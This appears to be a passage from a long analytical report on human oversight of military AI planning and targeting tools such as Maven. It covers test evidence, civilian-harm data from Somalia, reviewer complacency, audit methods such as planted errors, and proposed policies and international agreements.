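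DASH-3 didn't settle whether the tools had overcome this weakness. According to the U.S. Air Force, the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. The best tool's 97 percent is therefore weak evidence of how well it would plan in cloudy weather. Similarly, Ohlund said a single fix would have raised one vendor's valid recommendations in DASH-2 from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. That estimate covers problems where the errors had already been found, and only tests on new problems can show whether the fix works more widely.

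The conditions also help explain why the humans did so badly in DASH-3. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, with about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand and one hour to solve them all. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The humans forgot or misremembered details that the best tools retained.

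The company behind the best tool had put all the briefing data, including the spreadsheets and written guidance, into a consistent form beforehand. In a war, someone would have to keep doing this as new reports arrived. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The Air Force judged the plans itself. It doesn't seem to have disclosed who the judges were, how they decided whether a plan was viable, or whether they knew which plans came from software. If they knew, their hopes or doubts about AI could have affected the scores.

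MASH linked tools from different companies. One identified what was in the battlespace, another matched weapons and other capabilities to it, and a third produced courses of action. A battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. But linking tools compounds their errors. If each of three tools is right 97 percent of the time and they fail independently, all three will be right only about 91 percent of the time.

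Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later experiment in 2026 changed the rules of engagement mid-scenario. This is a useful test, because a tool that keeps applying the old rules would be dangerous in a real operation. An officer in the programme said the Air Force had built the framework to move tools to the classified networks used in war once an experiment had validated them. The published results don't include what share of the plans were viable, so outsiders can't judge how strict that validation is.

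### What 300 tests without an error prove

The West Point cadets relied more on an AI described as extensively tested. How many tests would justify that description?

Suppose a planning system makes no serious error in 300 tests. If its true error rate is p, and the tests are independent, the probability of getting through n tests without an error is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a 1 percent error rate has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300 tests, and a system with a higher error rate is even less likely to pass them all. By the usual statistical convention, passing all 300 therefore rules out error rates above 1 percent, but not lower ones.

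More generally, if a system makes no errors in n tests, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the 5 percent convention, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A rate of 1 percent would mean ten serious errors in 1,000 strikes. On the first day of the war with Iran, that would have meant a serious error about every two and a half hours. To lower the limit to one error in 1,000 strikes, the system would have to pass 3,000 tests without an error.

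Even these limits apply only if the tests resemble the war. If testers build all 300 tests from the same ten maps, they may never see a fault that appears only in dense forest. The enemy will also look for weaknesses to exploit. If they learn that the software associates army trucks with munitions, they might park some outside a food warehouse.

A test result applies only to the version tested, and Maven changed dozens of times after Minab. Testers can rerun the old problems on each new version, but developers who know those problems may end up with software that handles little else. A force that updates its software every week may therefore have a long record for the product but hardly any for the version its reviewers are using.

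### Trusting a system that decides as you would

Counting errors requires an agreed right answer, and some military decisions don't have one. Two experienced commanders may disagree about whether to attack now and take heavier losses or wait while the enemy digs in. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme to measure whether people would trust AI with such decisions.

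DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) borrows an approach from medical imaging. Radiologists may disagree about the boundary of an organ, so researchers compare the outline drawn by software with the range of outlines that experts draw. DARPA wanted to compare decisions in the same way. The programme's manager argued that fixed risk settings wouldn't suit the military because the commander's intent changes from one operation to the next.

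The programme started with medical triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. An assessment measured how strongly each person tended to:

- favour patients from their own unit
- give priority according to who was to blame for the situation
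- protect themselves from danger
- search for more casualties instead of staying with a patient.

The researchers then showed each participant decisions made by AI systems set to resemble that person closely, by systems set to resemble them very little, and by a baseline system with no such setting. The participant rated how much they trusted each system.

*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, explains how the company's systems imitate a person. A language model scores how strongly each option reflects a tendency, and a formula picks the option closest to the person's own score. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 out of 1 for favouring the home unit. If treating a comrade first scores 0.9 and treating a stranger first scores 0.2, the system picks treating the comrade first, because 0.9 is closer to 0.8.

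Participants trusted a system more if it decided as they did, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.22 for a single tendency and 0.23 for several at once, so similarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. But when participants had to delegate to either the aligned system or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time.

These results are compatible. Ratings vary for many reasons, including that some people rate everything highly. A forced choice removes much of this variation because the same person compares both systems and even a slight preference determines their choice.

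Neither result shows that the aligned system made better decisions. Suppose the comrade has a broken wrist and the stranger is bleeding to death. A medic who strongly favours the home unit might trust a system that treats the wrist first, even though the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a triage dataset in which the "correct" choice is the one that fits the chosen tendency.

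A planning system would be more useful if its proposals partly matched the commander's preferences. A commander who won't risk aircraft for a minor target doesn't want 50 proposals that risk them. But a system tuned to an aggressive commander will propose aggressive plans, and the commander will probably find them sensible, so any disagreement has to come from the reviewer.

The second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025. According to Kitware, it aims to let people delegate high-stakes decisions to AI with the human off the loop, and extends the work to cybersecurity. DARPA originally planned to use mass-casualty events for this phase. One goal is to raise preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60 to 85 percent.

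Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the goal differently, as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60 to 85 percent. That would be a much larger change. Medics who have to choose between two systems can't keep the decision for themselves, so an 85 percent preference for one system doesn't show how many would rather have used neither.

### Maven's record in the field

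Maven has been in use since 2017, so its record in real operations ought to be better evidence than a simulation. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Katrina Manson's book, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in snow, while soldiers identified them correctly 84 percent of the time. The models have changed a great deal since then, but there seem to be no comparable public figures for the current version.

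A strike can also be wrong when the system has recognized the object correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack during the 2019 American special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, which would count as a success in a test of recognition. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

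The same investigation also covers Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars compared alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. The last row is derived from its counts, as reported in Bot Mutiny.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
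| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths came from the higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in 7 (about 9 of 64) to one in 5 (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, chance alone could easily produce such a difference.

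The study can't show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without AI.

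Airwars could learn more by dividing its first period at March 2017, when the looser rules took effect, about nine months before Maven arrived. If strikes and deaths had already risen by that summer, the rules would better explain at least part of the increase, while a rise only after December would strengthen the case against Maven. The best evidence would be a list of the strikes that used Maven, but the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

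Shabibi concludes, more cautiously, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somali data neither confirms nor refutes that claim, so nobody should give the software more authority based on the claim.

Somalia was also a poor place for a system to earn trust, because a force that faces little pressure to investigate its errors will find fewer of them. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, told Manson it was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile American conflicts, and Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes there were lower. They were lower for the military, but people on the ground bore the risk of an early version's mistakes.

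### After a visible error

People can lose trust in a system much faster than they gained it. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from experiments in which people tended to avoid a forecasting program after watching it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. Some people lack trust from the start. The War Zone reports that in DARPA tests of AI assistants for fighter jets, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

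Judging by the number of errors alone, a reviewer should often lose only a little trust in a system after one error. If a system makes one serious error in 300 tests instead of none, the highest plausible error rate rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. That increase justifies more caution, but it is hardly a reason to switch the system off if the staff would make more errors without it.

The cause of the error usually matters more. Suppose a system labels a school bus as a troop carrier. If dirt on one drone's lens hid the bus's windows, cleaning the lens may solve the problem. If the system learned from images that contained no buses, every proposal to strike a large vehicle is in doubt. A commander who doesn't yet know the cause should return all vehicles to full review, but can probably keep the shorter review for depots. If the cause is an outdated database that also lists depots,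 depots need full review as well.

An obvious mistake can damage trust more than a subtle one, even if the subtle one is more dangerous. If software sent tanks on an air mission, any battle manager would notice and might wonder what else it had got wrong. Choosing an infrared weapon for a cloudy day is a subtler error that takes more expertise to catch, according to Breaking Defense. Reviewers who miss it have no reason to trust the system less. A plausible but wrong label on a building can likewise go unnoticed through several reviews, leaving trust in the system unchanged.

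Errors don't always reduce trust, though. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told the U.S. Air Force that some of the AI's answers were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. She treated them as a starting point and expected to do the remaining 20 percent herself. The same answer would be a serious failure if it went straight to a commander for approval. Her remark is also about how useful the AI was during a short exercise, so it doesn't show how often she would catch a dangerous mistake.

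### After a long run of good advice

A long run of correct advice gives reviewers good reason to trust a system, but it also weakens the checks that could show when that trust is no longer justified. Reviewers come to see checking as a waste of time, and they get less practice at spotting mistakes.

Less careful review can make a planning system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a system makes 10,000 proposals a year and 1 percent of them, or 100, are wrong. In the first year, careful reviewers catch 80 of the errors, so the recorded error rate is 0.8 percent. In the second year, the reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20, so the recorded rate falls to 0.2 percent. The unchanged software now looks four times as reliable. If a commander shortens the review in response, reviewers will catch even fewer errors and the record will look even better.

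To avoid this, the staff need a measure that doesn't depend on how alert the ordinary reviewers are. A separate team could fully investigate 200 randomly chosen proposals each month, including approved ones, using the same method every time. If 1 percent of proposals contained errors and the team missed none, it would find about two errors a month. A single month's result would be too uncertain to act on, but a year's 2,400 investigations would find about 24 errors.

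The commander also needs people who can take over when the software fails. With Maven, an Army cell of 20 people can do the work of 2,000, but if the other 1,980 have moved to different jobs, the force can't simply return to the old method. It would have to accept far fewer strikes or keep using a system it no longer trusts. A force that wants to be able to stop relying on the software has to decide in advance which targets it would stop striking, and keep enough trained analysts to handle the rest.

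## Requiring review and testing that it works

Even a force with enough trained analysts may not know whether they examine the plans they approve, because careful and careless approvals look the same in the file. An auditor from outside the review chain therefore needs evidence of what each reviewer did before approving a plan.

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, discuss "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame and has little or no power over the result. The two researchers, from the British government's defence laboratory, also list six conditions for real control, which an earlier NATO team developed:

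- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does
- enough time to do so
- an understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system, including where its information comes from
- the ability to predict how the system will behave.

Choice, influence, time and understanding are all matters of degree. An auditor can check the first three fairly directly, for instance by finding out whether the software let a reviewer ask for a strike at 17:30 or offered only "approve" and "reject". Understanding leaves less evidence, so the auditor has to test it or infer it from what the reviewer opened and wrote.

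### What to record

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes a continuous archive of how a system functioned, the sequence of decisions and what its operators entered. For a planning system, the archive should also include what the reviewer saw, because a recorded approval is hard to interpret without it. The table applies this to the munitions store.

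| Record | Invented example | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | A saved copy of the packet, with the software version | Whether the age of the imagery was visible | A visible warning may go unread |
| For how long | 11 minutes | Whether there was time to read the packet | The reviewer may have been on the phone |
| What the reviewer opened | The drone images, but not the intercepted message | Whether the reviewer went beyond the summary | A colleague may have read the message aloud |
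| What the reviewer changed | Moved the strike from 14:00 to 17:30 | Whether the review affected the plan | A sound plan needs no changes |
| Why the reviewer approved it | "Joinery and tyre shop close at 17:00" | Whether the reasons concern this particular target | Reviewers can paste the same sentence every time |

Records of how long officers spend on a review, which sources they open, what they change and what reasons they write are more useful together than separately. Suppose Officer A keeps a packet open for 11 minutes, opens none of the sources and writes "meets criteria". Officer B takes four minutes, studies the drone images, moves the strike to 17:30 and mentions a joinery workshop in the written reasons. An auditor who had only the times would think that Officer A had done the better review.

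The archive should include a saved copy of the packet because the data behind it will change. If someone corrects a database entry after a strike, an auditor who opens the live packet will see the corrected label and wonder how the reviewer missed it. A saved copy would also show investigators of the Minab strike how the software presented the old label.

Reviewers and their commander shouldn't be able to edit the archive, and the auditor shouldn't work for that commander. But if a force uses the records only to punish people, reviewers will soon learn to write reasons that protect them. Boardman and McNeish therefore want organisations to give people ways to report mistakes and losses of control, so that others can fix them quickly.

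### Time per decision and rejection rate

The average time per decision can hide a large number of very short reviews. If a staff spends 55 minutes on each of 10 packets and 20 seconds on each of the other 90, the average is 5.8 minutes but the median is 20 seconds. An auditor should look at the whole spread of times, and separately at those for strikes that put civilians at risk.

A very short review can still be adequate. An analyst who has watched a depot for a month may need only 30 seconds to confirm that a new packet describes it correctly. The auditor can look for that earlier work in the archive.

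A low rejection rate may mean that the proposals are good or that the reviewers are inattentive. Suppose one system makes 10 wrong proposals in 1,000 and its reviewers reject all 10, while another makes 100 wrong proposals in 1,000 and its reviewers reject only 10 of them. If neither group of reviewers rejects any good proposals, both have a rejection rate of 1 percent, but the second group has approved 90 wrong actions.

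A commander should not set a target for rejections. Reviewers told to reject 5 percent of proposals can meet the target by returning packets with spelling mistakes. The rejection rate also misses some of the best reviews. A reviewer who moved the strike on the munitions store to 17:30 would protect the joiners, but the review would count as an approval. An auditor should count changes separately and check how many affected the target, the timing, the weapon or the expected harm.

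### Planting errors in exercises

Review times and rejection rates can't show how many errors reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many there were. In an exercise, testers can plant errors themselves. They take packets for which they know the right answer, alter some, and mix these with the rest. One altered packet might have the coordinates of the building next door, and another might omit a report that a clinic has opened nearby. Reviewers then check the packets without knowing which ones were altered.

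Suppose the testers plant 30 errors and the reviewers catch 27, or 90 percent. With so few errors, luck could have affected the result considerably. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible values for the true detection rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors caught (0.9), n is the number planted (30), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is 0.855 ± 0.111, or about 74 to 97 percent. (The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give an upper limit slightly above 100 percent.)

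If the same reviewers faced the 50 wrong proposals in the earlier example, they would miss about 2 at a detection rate of 97 percent and about 13 at 74 percent. A commander might accept 2 misses but not 13, and couldn't tell from this test which to expect. If the testers planted 300 errors and the reviewers caught 270, the interval would narrow to about 86 to 93 percent.

The overall rate can also conceal a weakness. Suppose the 30 errors were of two kinds:

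| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong coordinates or time | 20 | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| Outdated label on a building | 10 | 7 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| All errors | 30 | 27 | 90% | 74% to 97% |

These reviewers are good at catching mistakes that a computer could check for, but much worse at catching the kind that led to the Minab strike. Ten examples are too few to measure how much worse.

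A planted-error test should also count how many good proposals the reviewers reject, since someone who rejects every packet will appear to catch every error. A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer rejected the packet because of the planted error. If a reviewer returns the packet with the missing clinic because of a typing mistake, that shouldn't count.

The results will probably still be too favourable. Reviewers who know they are in an exercise are likely to be more alert, and they see errors more often than in a real operation, so they have more reason to keep looking. The test also covers only the kinds of error the testers thought of. Investigating a random sample of real proposals is slower, but it can uncover kinds nobody expected.

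Planting errors in reviewers' ordinary work can make the test more realistic. Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that they were fake. A military could do the same with strike proposals, but it would need a technical block to stop any approved fake from reaching a unit. Reviewing the fakes would also take time, so this would be better done in quiet periods than at the start of a war.

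### Who is responsible when approval is nominal

Suppose an audit finds that an officer approved a wrong strike after 20 seconds, with no access to the sources. Boardman and McNeish say that people with little or no influence over a system could not be responsible for what it does. This seems right about the error hidden in the packet, which the officer could not have found. But the officer may still be responsible for signing a statement that the target had passed a check, and whoever allowed only 20 seconds bears more responsibility.

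Organisations often blame the last person to touch the controls. Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies people and automation, calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew after an investigation and later charged the captain with homicide. However, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody who developed or introduced the system is known to have faced consequences.

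DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, would assign responsibility according to where the mistake arose. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If the target's hat wasn't blue, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, its designers and testers may be responsible. If it could never distinguish the two colours and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be responsible.

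This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but DiNapoli assumes that the state had ensured meaningful control. If approval was only nominal, the state hadn't done so, and an inquiry would have to look at who designed the review, who set its pace and who knew it wasn't working. DiNapoli concedes that responsibility may be hard to determine in practice, and that any thorough inquiry has to start with traceability and records.

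### What the Pentagon's software rules require

Directive 3000.09 mostly doesn't cover planning software, but the Pentagon's purchasing rules do. Under the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, a programme office writes a set of plans before development begins. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined whether these rules and the related guidance cover what an office should do about AI.

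They imagined two programmes and followed both through the planning phase. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human. The other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent. "Partial" meant that relevant guidance existed but wasn't specific enough for different offices to apply it consistently.

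For the targeting system, only testing received an "explicit" rating. Human oversight was rated "partial", as were data governance, security and traceability, and maintenance after delivery. The department has extensive principles on responsible AI, but the pathway doesn't require an oversight plan or a specific review of whether a programme follows those principles. An office could therefore start development without anyone having checked that users will be able to override the system.

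The same gap matters less for the flight planner, because a reviewer can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather. The ordinary software rules are therefore generally enough. Someone reviewing a target recommendation also has to recognise when the system is working outside the conditions it is suited to.

Lugo and Davis also found no clear requirement to link each release of a system to the exact data, model and settings behind it. After a bad strike, the programme office might not be able to tell whether the cause was a software flaw, corrupted training data or a tampered model. An archive of what reviewers saw wouldn't identify the cause, because it would record the wrong label but not where the label came from.

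The study is limited because one analyst did all the rating, the programmes were fictional, and the analysis stopped before development began. It therefore shows what the written rules require, not what programme offices do. A conscientious office could still write an oversight plan with automatic records and planted-error tests, but an auditor can't fault an office that doesn't, because no rule requires the plan.

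### Judgment, control or a minimum time

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that the department should stop concentrating on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. Humans design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it, so Deveraux would define "appropriate human judgment" across the whole engagement. The proposed policy would rest on four pillars:

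- **Certification:** operators and planners train on the weapon and qualify to use it.
- **Authority:** policy states which level of command may release which weapon.
- **Restrictions:** a checklist covers matters such as the area, the permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability:** the military investigates unintended engagements and shares the lessons, possibly through a database like the one for aviation mishaps.

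An auditor could check whether a staff had met most of these requirements. Deveraux's broader claim, that humans are always in control of such weapons, is less useful as a test because no weapon could fail it.

The framework covers autonomous weapons, not planning software, but it would make reviewing plans more important. Deveraux considers judgment sufficient if a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful engagement. If a planning system drafted the plan, much of the human judgment behind the weapon would be the staff's review of that draft. If that review is a formality, a person might not examine the target at any later point.

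DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard and to stop describing oversight in terms of loops, since a person can be in the loop without paying attention. DiNapoli would call control meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise it as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another.

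Of the proposals, this one most clearly covers planning software, because the standard would apply to developing and selecting targets as well as to the attack. DiNapoli points out that software that nominates targets usually falls outside Directive 3000.09 and often outside the legal reviews of new weapons.

Its weakness is assuming that more of one kind of control can make up for less of another. Thorough testing could justify a shorter review if the errors came from the software's design. But at Minab the error was in the data, and no testing before delivery would have revealed what had happened to one building in Iran.

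Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to set firmer limits. In April 2026 it proposed giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI based the figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It says people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps up to about seven.

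Five seconds isn't enough time to find out whether a building is a school, though it may be enough to notice a car in the next lane. ARI calls the limit a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it. ARI also says in its paper that an operator with ten seconds or less can't properly assess and override a recommendation.

The rule wouldn't apply to planning software whose proposals wait for approval, and it would change little if it did. At five seconds each, one person could review 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described would easily satisfy the rule.

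ARI's other proposal would matter more for planning software, because it applies to military AI systems generally. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, a system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A model card would list its training data, the conditions in which it had passed tests, its known failures and the uses for which it was unsuitable. A reviewer could then learn, for example, that the software had never been trained or tested on operations in snow. The system would need to be certified again after major updates.

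### The objection that fixed rules cost speed and flexibility

Deveraux objects to sweeping restrictions because the right amount of caution depends on the situation. A unit about to lose its position can accept less certainty about a target than a staff planning a strike near civilians. If only the most senior commanders could release autonomous weapons, a tactical tool would become a strategic one and units would seldom get to use it. Deveraux also cites Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who argues that direct human control over every part of an engagement would be impractical and overburden people in combat.

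ARI accepts much of the case for speed. It agrees that a side that observes and decides faster has an advantage, and that an autonomous platform can continue its mission when the enemy jams its communications. Boardman and McNeish add that people may have too many systems to supervise or too much information to process.

Kahn (2025) makes a different objection in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, arguing that requiring a human can create a false sense of security and give people under stress more to do. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the angle more safely than they can. They remain responsible for the aircraft even though they aren't steering it.

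DiNapoli replies that control doesn't require a person to repeat all the machine's work, just as a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument. The argument from military advantage is also too broad, since it could count against any restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons.

These objections are stronger for weapons in flight than for plans under review. Jamming may cut off a drone, but the reviewer of a plan is usually in contact with the software that produced it. A catapult launch also has a known right answer and happens in much the same way every time, while often neither is true of choosing a target. A minimum review time slows a force down, but keeping records takes very little time, because the software can save almost everything automatically and the reviewer only has to write the reason. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 342 targets a day would take less than three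 hours of staff time in total.

### What states have agreed

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including planning software. Kahn notes that it refers to automation bias, and so does the working text of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. But the declaration is voluntary and has no inspectors, so a state that endorses it can say its reviewers understand automation bias without showing anyone how many planted errors they catch.

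At talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons in November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The governments did agree to start drafting rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, and that whether it will be binding is undecided. Unless the scope of the rules is widened, they won't cover software that proposes a target and waits for a human to approve it.

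Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

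Bessent's wording is broad enough to include planning software, but an officer who approves a strike after three seconds would also count as "involved". The agreement he described does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so neither government has a published text to hold the other to.
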